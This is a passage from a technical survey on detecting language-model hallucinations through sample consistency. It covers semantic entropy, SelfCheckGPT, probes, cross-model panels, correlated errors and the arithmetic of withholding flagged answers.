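Sampled answers can also differ only in precision. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions treats them as different answers, as it did with the two forms of BSkyB's launch date. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that uses these one-way implications.

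The method starts from the same clusters as semantic entropy and draws an arrow from each cluster to every cluster it implies. It then picks out the most specific answers, those that no other answer implies. Each one gets its own share of the probability plus the shares of everything it implies. The method rescales these totals to sum to one, computes their entropy, and multiplies it by 1 + d, where d is the fraction of pairs among the most specific answers that contradict each other.

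| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Logical-graph score |
|---|---|---|
| "1926" four times, "the 1920s" four times, "the early 20th century" twice | 1.05 | 0 |
| "1926" three times, "1929" three times, "the 1920s" four times | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| "1926" once, "the 1920s" nine times | 0.33 | 0 |

Semantic entropy gives the first two rows almost the same score, although only the second contains a contradiction. In the first row, every answer is compatible with 1926, so the new score is zero. In the second, 1926 and 1929 each receive a total of 0.7, which rescales to 0.5. These values give an entropy of 0.69, which is doubled because the two years contradict each other.

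The third row shows a weakness of this approach. Only one sample in ten names a year, 1926. The other nine fit 1927 just as well, but the method counts them all as support for 1926. If the user sees the answer "1926" and the model made up the year, the method gives no warning, while semantic entropy would give a small one.

Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of short questions. Averaged over the models, at least one answer implied another on 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions. One answer therefore often implies another even when a test expects a single answer.

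The AUROC gain over semantic entropy was up to 0.07 and tended to be larger where nested answers were more common. For Falcon 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.75 on questions from Google searches and from 0.82 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, though the second gain is within the margin of error. Kernel Language Entropy, which also treats one-way entailment as partial agreement, reached 0.73 and 0.84, so most of the improvement on this model does not require the logical graph.

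### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Long answers pose a different problem, because two passages can agree on most points and differ on a few. Suppose a biography contains 20 facts, and each appears in its usual form in 95% of samples. If the facts vary independently, only about 36% of samples will have all 20 in that form. Clustering whole passages would then give a mostly reliable text a score that indicates disagreement, without showing which facts were in doubt.

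SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, scores one sentence at a time. In one version, a language model checks whether another passage sampled from the same prompt supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's risk score is the average over all the sampled passages. If 15 of 20 passages support the sentence and five do not, the score is 0.25.

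Another version replaces the language model with an entailment model. The simplest version counts words across the sampled passages and gives a sentence a high score if it contains a word that is rare in them. An invented name or date is often such a word.

Muhammed and colleagues report how well these versions did on the SelfCheckGPT team's biography sentences, which came from 238 passages. The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve. Because 73% of the sentences were at least slightly inaccurate, random scores would get about 0.73 in the first column and 0.27 in the second.

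| Version | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

All three versions are far better than chance, and counting words gives most of the improvement. Counting words probably works because biographies consist largely of names, places and dates. It would work less well on an argument, where the same words can lead to opposite conclusions.

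Checking sentences this way can also cause false alarms, because a passage about other parts of the person's life may not support a true sentence. If four of 20 passages mention a true fact and the rest leave it out, the fact's score is 0.8, the same as for an invented claim that appears in four passages.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they considered regenerating each sentence of a biography. One sample might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Such samples differ because the model could continue with any of several topics, even if its answers about each topic would be consistent. They therefore turned each claim into questions, so that every new answer would address the same point.

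1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's risk score.

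They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false. Checking each claim requires 18 new answers, so checking a biography with about seven claims requires nearly 130.

GPT-4 often declined to answer. Because three replies of "unknown" would form a single cluster and make the model look fairly certain, the researchers set the entropy to its maximum if more than half the answers contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

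Two simpler checks served as comparisons for semantic entropy. The first was GPT-4's answer when asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The second was the share of "yes" replies when GPT-4 was shown the new answers and then asked ten times whether the claim was true. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either. It also gave the highest accuracy when the system withheld only a few claims, but after the system had withheld the riskiest 20%, the second check was slightly more accurate.

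This is the best evidence from the 2024 study that disagreement can reveal errors in text longer than a sentence, but the test is small. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The real uncertainty is larger, because claims from the same biography are not independent.

The scoring rule also discards useful information, because entropy depends on the sizes of the clusters but not on which one contains the original claim. Suppose a biography gives a birth year of 1931, and this claim is clustered with three new answers. If two of the new answers are 1931 and one is 1934, the clusters have sizes 3 and 1 and the entropy is 0.56. If all three are 1934, the sizes and the entropy are the same, but the evidence against the claim is much stronger because every new answer contradicts it. The share of new answers that contradict the claim would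 be 0.33 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Farquhar and colleagues found that writing the questions was the main source of errors in the procedure, because some questions missed the point of the claim. Another possible weakness is that the prompts for new answers include the biography up to that point. This text makes clear what the question is about but may contain earlier mistakes.

### Mistakes that follow from earlier mistakes

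A language model bases each new token on everything before it, including its own errors. Suppose a model, asked where a scientist studied, would answer Cambridge with probability 0.4, and Edinburgh and Manchester with probability 0.3 each. The entropy is 1.09, so a detector would probably flag the claim. The model writes "Cambridge", which is wrong, and then has to name her college.

With Cambridge already in the text, the model might name Trinity College nine times out of ten. The entropy of that answer is only 0.33, although the answer is certainly wrong. Without the earlier text, the model would name Trinity only about 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). The false college looks certain only because the earlier mistake has ruled out the alternatives, and it would not recur consistently across independent samples.

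*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one false claim follows another. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long answers to questions on 401 topics, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. The middle columns of the table cover only responses that contained both true and false claims, which reduces the influence of topics a model knew nothing about. The last two columns compare the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it.

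| Model | Next claim false after a true one | Next claim false after a false one | Ratio | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, following false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The larger models made fewer false claims, but in their responses a false claim raised the risk of another by a larger factor. False claims also became more common as a response went on, and for the 8B model they were nearly twice as frequent at the end as at the start.

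The ratios alone do not prove that one mistake causes the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti therefore used a larger model to adjust the token probabilities in the gap between two consecutive false claims. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and the strength of the adjustment.

However, the experiment used only responses in which the second claim was false, so any change that made the model write something else would have replaced some of those claims with true ones. For the 8B model, the adjustment prevented 33% to 39% of the false claims, but the table shows that half the claims after a false one are true even without the adjustment. This comparison is rough because the chosen responses may have covered harder topics, but it leaves the causal effect uncertain.

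In a run of false claims, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to miss a larger share of the later claims, which also outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858.

The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities changed in a similar way. It jumped when the first false claim began, but half of that increase disappeared within one token. Once the model has chosen a name or date, the next few words are usually easy to predict, whether or not the choice was right.

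But conditioning cannot fully explain the drop in semantic entropy, because the samples in this test did not contain the earlier mistake. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 separate responses to the original prompt. An entailment model sorted the responses by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy of the three groups.

This rule may give low scores to very specific claims. If one response wrongly places a scientist at Cambridge and then names her college, most of the other 25 may not mention a college. If all 25 count as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim about her college, the entropy is zero, even though none of them supports it. The judge version of SelfCheckGPT would give the same claim a risk score close to 1. Part of the 28% to 34% drop may therefore come from this scoring rule.

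The comparison also includes only false claims. If entropy falls as much for true claims late in a response, a detector could still rank the later claims correctly. Chakrabarti does not claim that semantic entropy does worse than other detectors on these errors, and leaves a direct comparison to future work.

Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies is more exposed to the problem in the Cambridge example because its prompts include the earlier text. Leaving that text out would let the new answers vary again, but the questions can also contain the mistake. "Which Cambridge college did she attend?" assumes that she went to Cambridge. A checker would have to test the Cambridge claim first and treat every later claim that depends on it as equally doubtful.

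## What other signals add

A self-consistency detector gives its lowest risk score when all of a model's sampled answers mean the same thing, whether the answer is right or wrong. Telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases requires a signal that does not come from comparing the samples. The main candidates differ in what access they need and whether someone has to grade answers first.

| Signal | Access required | Graded answers |
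|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Not needed |
| Logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities | The model's internals | Not needed |
| Classifier that predicts semantic entropy | The model's internals | Not needed |
| Classifier that predicts correctness | The internals of the model or of a second one | Needed |
| Agreement with other models | Text of the answers | Not needed |
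| Sources, tests and proofs | Text of the answer | Not needed, but the source, test or proof checker must exist |

The last column refers only to building the score. With any signal, you still need some graded answers to choose an alarm threshold with a known error rate.

### Token probabilities

A model may give the same wrong date in all ten samples whether the probability of that date is 0.99 or 0.8. Token probabilities distinguish the two cases from a single answer. They can therefore catch errors that look consistent only because the sample was small, but not errors to which the model gives a probability close to 1.

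Some commercial interfaces report the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. Pawar and colleagues used these to compute a score called TopK. At each position, they rescale the candidates' probabilities to sum to one and take their entropy. They average these entropies over all positions and all ten samples, then add the variance of the samples' average log-probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 2021 and 0.4 to 2022, the entropy at that token is 0.67. In a ten-token answer whose other tokens are certain, the average is only 0.07, so a single doubtful token can have little effect on the score of a long answer.

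Pawar and colleagues then looked only at questions where all the samples fell into one cluster. On every task except questions about a short passage, six of the seven, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But depending on the task, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers scored below the median right answer. A score unrelated to correctness would put 50% of them there, so token probabilities helped a good deal on some tasks and not at all on others.

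Performance also depends on how many candidates per token the provider reveals. In one test on finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate, which makes the entropy part of the score zero. The remaining part, the variance between samples, gave AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81, above standard semantic entropy on all seven tasks. But if all ten answers repeat an error word for word, their probabilities are identical and the variance is also zero.

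Another score, CoCoA (Vashurin et al., 2025), multiplies the negative log-probability of the main answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. An answer with a probability of 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.9 scores 0.69 × 0.1, or 0.07. Because the score is a product, it falls to zero when all the samples match the main answer, however improbable that answer was, a weakness that a sum would not have. With GPT-5.4, one version of CoCoA had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.77.

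Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on both kinds of signal. The type that always used both had the best or tied-best AUROC in 11 of 26 model-task combinations, and was within 0.05 of the best in 20. But they trained it on graded answers to the same task and did not test it on a new one.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible token, instead of probabilities. The software gets probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which discards the overall size of the logits. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded size indicates how well training prepared the model for the question.

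Their method clusters the samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then averages the logits of the chosen tokens in each answer, adds up these averages within the cluster, divides by the total number of samples and reverses the sign. A higher score means more risk. With an average logit of 20, a cluster of all ten samples scores −20 and a cluster of seven of the ten scores −14. If the average logit is only 15, a cluster of all ten scores −15. The score can therefore differ between two questions even when the samples all agree on both.

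On such questions, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67 for two models on Chinese and English trivia, where semantic entropy can only score 0.50. Over all questions, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary token probabilities, so the experiment does not show that the size of the logits adds anything to those probabilities. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same when the same number is added to every logit. The loss therefore does not force the size of the logits to track what a model has learned, and the relation may hold for some models but not others.

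### What the internal states reveal

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Researchers have trained probes to predict either how much the model's answers vary or whether its answer is right.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained the first kind in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. For each question, they stored the hidden state near the end of a single answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained the probe to predict each question's group from the hidden state. This training doesn't require knowing the right answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, and a variant that reads the last token of the prompt needs none.

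The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 in most settings. One experiment tested whether they had learned more than patterns specific to one question set. Adding a helpful passage to trivia questions raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe also predicted lower entropy, although its training had included no such passages. However, some of the highest scores seem to have a trivial cause. One set contained many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of question.

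Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with probes trained on graded answers. On new questions from the training sets, both kinds detected errors about equally well. On question sets that neither had trained on, the entropy probes were better for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. The questions in all four sets had short factual answers, so the advantage may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

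An entropy probe mainly saves computation. A perfect one would give the same scores as semantic entropy, so it would rate every consistent error as low risk. To catch those errors, a probe has to learn something about correctness that the samples do not show.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on ten tasks, and found that a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the useful token is the last one in "Hartford". For Mistral 7B, reading the last token of the answer instead of the last token of the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

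These probes transferred poorly. Most scored above 0.5 on tasks they had not trained on, but Orgad and colleagues reversed any score that did worse than chance, which requires labels. Even with this allowance, the probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the tokens of the answer itself, a score that needs no training. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A correctness probe is therefore a reasonable choice for a new task that closely resembles a graded one, but otherwise adds little to token-level scores.

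Consistent errors were also hard to recognise from a model's hidden states. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained further probes to predict the pattern of those answers from the hidden state of one. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that single-model classifiers did worse on consistent errors.

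A correctness probe can also choose between a model's samples. On questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, picking the answer with the best probe score raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The model's hidden states evidently held information that its usual answers did not reflect. This method cannot help when none of the samples is right.

### Asking a second model

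A second model could expose a model's consistent errors if it didn't share them. Tan and colleagues found that this was often the case. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

They used this in a probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the second model's hidden states estimates the risk that the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and one from the first model's hidden states. On consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other one. They used graded answers to train the classifiers and set the weight.

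Part of the improvement comes from using a stronger model to read the answers. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the probe on its own hidden states scored 0.825 on one set of consistent errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight for the first model's states was zero. A 3-billion-parameter Llama was slightly worse than the first model on its own, but adding it still raised the combined score to 0.845, so a different view also has some value. Since the second model reads only text, it could also check answers from a commercial chatbot whose hidden states are not available.

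Comparing answers across models requires no training. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure how similar a model's samples are to each other and to other models' answers. If the samples have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but 0.60 to the other models' answers, the gap is 0.35. They add this gap, as a risk score, to the usual measure of self-disagreement. Across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, the sum ranked answers better than self-disagreement alone, and the gap flagged confident errors that self-disagreement missed.

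### A panel of models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) tests a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solves a problem once without seeing the others' work. The panel's answer is the most common one, and its confidence is the share of models that gave that answer.

To compare this with resampling one model, Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. One method chose the most common answer among the 12, and the other chose the answer that most panel members had also reached. The table gives each method's accuracy and the highest accuracy any method could achieve with those 12 solutions. The last column gives the shared-error floor, the rate at which all four models give the same wrong answer when they answer directly.

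| Questions | Vote among 12 samples | Panel's choice | Best possible | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 1.4% |
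| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

The panel chose better on every set, though the gain on GPQA is within the margin of error, and the 20-point gain on AIME 2024 comes from six problems out of 30. Even with 32 samples, Qwen3-235B reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, while the four models answering once each reached 70.0%. When Liu compared panels with resampled models of the same average accuracy, the panels still led by 13 to 17 points on AIME 2024, but their lead almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

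In the same matched comparison on AIME 2024, a model's agreement with itself separated right from wrong decisions better than agreement across the panel did, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. A method that chooses better answers is therefore not necessarily better at detecting errors. The panel is a useful addition to self-consistency, but these results do not support replacing one with the other.

### How to estimate the shared-error floor

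Liu derives the floor from four quantities. M is the number of models and a is their average accuracy. The correlation between their errors is ρ, and s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1,

floor = sᴹ × (1 − a)k/k × ((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)

The fractions give the chance that all the models are wrong, and sᴹ is the chance that, if they are, they all give the same wrong answer. The formula includes the correlation because some questions are harder than others for every model, so when one model is wrong, another is more likely to be wrong too.

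For GPQA, Liu measured ρ at 0.46 and s at 0.49. If the four models have an average accuracy of 30%, k is 1.17 and the four fractions are 0.70, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.92. The first model is then wrong on 70% of questions, and the fourth is wrong on 92% of the questions that the other three get wrong. All four are wrong on 48% of questions. Multiplying by 0.49⁴, or 0.058, gives a floor of 2.8%, compared with 1.4% if the errors were independent. A fuller version of the formula also allows the models to agree on the second, third or fourth most common wrong answer, which raises the estimate to 3.0%, the rate that Liu measured.

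The formula can greatly underestimate how often wrong models agree when misconceptions cluster on particular questions. Suppose half the questions contain a trap that leads every wrong model to the same answer, and the other half contain none. The average s is 0.5, so the formula gives a 6% chance that four wrong models agree. The true chance is 50%, and adding models would not lower it. Something like this may have happened on OlympiadBench, where the simple formula predicted a floor of 0.5% and the fuller one predicted 2.2%, but the measured floor was 4.0%.

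That measurement also weakens Liu's summary that the floor is near zero on mathematics and higher on science, because OlympiadBench's floor is above GPQA's. The zeros on AIME come from only 60 problems, so they would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 4%. All the formula's inputs except M require knowing which answers are right. A user can run a panel on an ungraded task, but Liu estimates that predicting the task's floor takes a few hundred graded problems.

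Errors that all the models share can be rare overall and still make up a large share of the answers that look safest. On GPQA, the four models were unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions and wrong on six of those, or 23%. On MMLU-Pro, they were unanimous on 48% of questions and wrong on 30% of those. On MATH-500, unanimous answers were wrong only 0.5% of the time.

Liu examined the six shared errors on GPQA. Two were grading errors, in which the models' answer matched the reference but was in a different format. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole where the reference gave it per gram, which is arguably a difference of convention. A physics problem gives clearer evidence of a shared mistake. All four models calculated 2,500 revolutions, but the reference was 3,536. The numbers differ by a factor of √2, which suggests that every model made the same wrong assumption about the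 set-up.

### How alike different models' errors are

Models from different developers learn from overlapping text, so their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Related models did this especially often, but so did some pairs with no publicly stated connection. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so replacing a panel's members with better models may lower their error rates but make the remaining errors harder to detect from disagreement.

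The 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found need not contradict this, because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose a model makes 100 consistent errors, and a stronger model answers 80 of those questions correctly and repeats the first model's error on ten. The repeated errors are 10% of the first model's errors but half of the questions that both models get wrong. Tan and colleagues also used open questions and required the second model to repeat the error in every sample. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers, so errors match more often.

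In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models can outvote a strong one when they share a misconception, but without labels a user may not know which model is strong.

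In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined confident errors, mainly in GPT models. In a smaller check that added three Claude models, confident errors recurred across the two developers' models more often than the models' separate error rates would predict.

How much does it help, then, to choose a second model from a different developer? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

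p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. So a more accurate second model can help more than a less similar one.

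Their measurements on 15 open-weight models fit this. When one kind of probe was used to read each model's judgement, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, shared acceptance was slightly higher across families than within them. True-or-false judgements are a hard case for a panel because two models that are both wrong necessarily agree.

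Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without labels, that models share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, both models must be wrong about one of them. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim ten times, and in six of those cases they also accept the true one. The six contradictions prove a shared-error rate of at least 6%. The other four errors go undetected, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. A low count of contradictions is therefore not evidence that a panel of models is reliable.

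They then trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Other classifiers trained on correctness also do worse on new tasks. The detector worked as well with one model's hidden states as with both models'.

Correlation between models also limits what large panels can do. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, gave only about as much information as two independent ones. Letting the models confer could make this worse. Dhayalkar (2026, *Network Topology Does Not Matter*) simulated populations of small models, based on measured exchanges between them. For four of the eight models tested, the populations converged on confident belief in false claims. Panel members should therefore answer before they see each other's answers.

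### Checks that do not rely on agreement

Running a program, checking a proof or reading a source can expose an error that every model makes. Programs give the clearest comparison, because researchers can measure agreement and correctness separately. Liu had the four models write programs for 164 tasks and ran them on the same inputs, about 25 per task, counting programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs. All four agreed on 147 tasks, where 95.2% of the chosen programs passed the tests, compared with 52.9% on the other 17. Of the roughly 15 failures, seven were on tasks where all four agreed. Comparing the programs' outputs did not reveal those seven, but tests with known correct outputs did.

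Such tests exist for much professional software, but someone has to write them for a new program. This is often easier than writing the program, since a test needs only an input and the right output. Passing the tests shows only that the program is right on the cases they include. If a language model writes the tests, it may build its misreading of the task into them.

Some mathematical answers, such as a proposed solution to an equation, are easy to check by substitution. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a full proof if someone has written the statement and the proof in its formal language. The checker does not establish that the formal statement means what the user intended. Translating an informal task into a precise one is error-prone, as the widely varying specifications in the coding experiment described earlier illustrate.

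A system can check factual claims by searching a database, a collection of documents or the web and comparing the answer with what it finds. Kossen and colleagues note that such checks do not depend on the model's uncertainty and can correct errors as well as flag them, but that they add cost and delay and may be less effective for reasoning. These checks work best where an authoritative record exists, such as a company's accounts or the text of a statute. A general web search is less independent, because the pages it returns may repeat a misconception the model learned in training. The program that compares the answer with the source is usually also a language model and can misread the source.

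Many questions have no such check when someone needs the answer. The outcome of a forecast is not yet known, a diagnosis may come before the test that would confirm it, and a lawyer may ask how a new statute applies before any court has ruled.

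## Why fewer errors does not mean none

Without an outside check, a system can judge its answers only by their risk scores, and its operator has to decide what to do with the high-risk ones. Farquhar and colleagues list three options: refusing to answer, warning the user, or searching for supporting material. The detector doesn't correct errors itself, so its value depends on what happens to the answers it flags and on how many errors it misses.

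Selective answering means withholding the riskiest answers and giving the rest. Farquhar and colleagues measured its benefit by computing the accuracy of the remaining answers at many thresholds and summarising these accuracies as the area under a curve. In the earlier example with five answers, the accuracies range from 60% to 100% and average 80%. But a system in use has a single threshold, so its users get the accuracy at that threshold rather than the average.

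### The errors that remain

Four quantities determine how many errors reach the user. The model gets a share e of the questions wrong, and a share c of those errors are consistent. The detector flags a share t of the arbitrary errors (its hit rate) and a share f of the right answers (its false-alarm rate). It flags no consistent errors, because the samples agree on them.

If the system withholds every flagged answer, it removes e(1 − c)t of all questions as wrong answers and (1 − e)f as right ones. The errors left are the consistent ones, ec, and the arbitrary ones that the detector missed, e(1 − c)(1 − t). Dividing them by the share of questions still answered gives

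error rate among answered questions = e[c + (1 − c)(1 − t)] / [1 − e(1 − c)t − (1 − e)f]

The table applies the formula to two invented models, each answering 10,000 questions, with t at 90% and f at 15%. The stronger model makes fewer errors, but more of them are consistent, which matches the trend Tan and colleagues found as models grew.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before flagging (e) | 20% | 5% |
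| Consistent share of errors (c) | 40% | 70% |
| Consistent errors, all shown | 800 | 350 |
| Arbitrary errors withheld | 1,080 | 135 |
| Arbitrary errors shown | 120 | 15 |
| Right answers withheld | 1,200 | 1,425 |
| Right answers shown | 6,800 | 8,075 |
| Questions answered | 77% | 84% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 11.9% | 4.3% |

The detector removes more than half of the weaker model's errors and lowers its error rate from 20% to 11.9%. For the stronger model, the system withholds 16% of the questions, but the error rate falls only from 5% to 4.3%.

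A better detector of arbitrary errors would hardly change this. If t were 100%, the error rates would be 10.5% and 4.2%, because all the consistent errors would remain. Eliminating false alarms as well would bring them to 9.1% and 3.6%. No method that relies only on disagreement can achieve lower error rates on these two sets of answers.

Flagging can even raise the error rate. It helps only if the detector flags a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, which means that (1 − c)t must exceed f. With t at 90% and f at 15%, flagging stops helping when more than 83% of the errors are consistent, and withholding answers at random would then work better.

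The trade is worth making only if a wrong answer does enough harm. With the weaker model, the system gives up 1,200 right answers to stop 1,080 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With the stronger model, it gives up 1,425 to stop 135, so the harm has to be more than ten times the good. A wrong drug dose could easily be that harmful, but a wrong release date for a film would not be.

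Sending flagged answers to a reviewer keeps the correct ones from being lost. If the reviewer corrects every flagged error, the system answers all 10,000 questions, with 920 errors remaining for the weaker model and 365 for the stronger. Reviewers find fewer errors per answer checked with the stronger model, since only about one in twelve of its flagged answers is wrong. Reviewers who see so few errors may start to approve answers without checking them, and the formula does not account for this.

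### A good AUROC with few errors caught

A 90% hit rate at a 15% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, it requires an AUROC of about 0.95. Semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on the arbitrary errors that Tan and colleagues collected. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.88 gives a hit rate of about 73% at a 15% false-alarm rate, which would leave error rates of about 14% for the weaker model and 4.6% for the stronger.

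The assumption about bell curves matters because detectors with the same AUROC can have very different hit rates. Suppose Detector A scores 58% of wrong answers above every right answer and gives the other 42% the same spread of scores as right answers. Detector B scores 58% of right answers below every wrong answer and gives the other 42% the same spread of scores as wrong answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × ½, or 0.79. The table gives the share of all wrong answers each one catches.

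| False-alarm rate | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 12% |
| 15% | 64% | 36% |

Detector B resembles a self-consistency detector on a task where the model answers easy questions consistently but varies its answers on all the others. It is good at identifying answers that need no review but poor at finding errors when reviewers can tolerate few false alarms, which is often the case. If a bank's system gives 10,000 answers a day and 9,500 are right, reviewers would receive 1,425 right answers a day at a 15% false-alarm rate and 95 at a 1% rate.

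For this reason, Pawar and colleagues compared their detectors at false-alarm rates from 1% to 15% as well as by AUROC. At the strictest limits, 1% to 3%, semantic entropy alone did not catch the most errors on any of the five tasks where the detectors best separated right answers from wrong ones. TopK, a score based on token probabilities, caught the most on ambiguous questions and on questions that combine several facts. Classifiers trained on graded answers caught the most on the other three tasks: finance and law, short passages, and handwritten cheques.

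When the limit on false alarms rose from 5% to 15%, the detectors caught substantially more errors on finance and law questions, short passages and cheques, but hardly any more on financial summaries or long documents. The best type of detector also changed with the limit on three of the tasks, so a team that can tolerate only 2% false alarms may choose the wrong detector if it relies on a comparison at 15%.

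These hit rates are imprecise, especially at low false-alarm limits. Pawar and colleagues computed the rates separately on fifths of each question set, or at most 40 questions. With that few, a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and a 15% limit allows at most six.

The way the samples cluster limits the hit rate. On ambiguous questions, 39% of the wrong answers had zero entropy, so no threshold above zero could catch more than 61% of the errors. On financial summaries, 99% of the wrong answers had zero entropy, so such a threshold could catch at most 1%.

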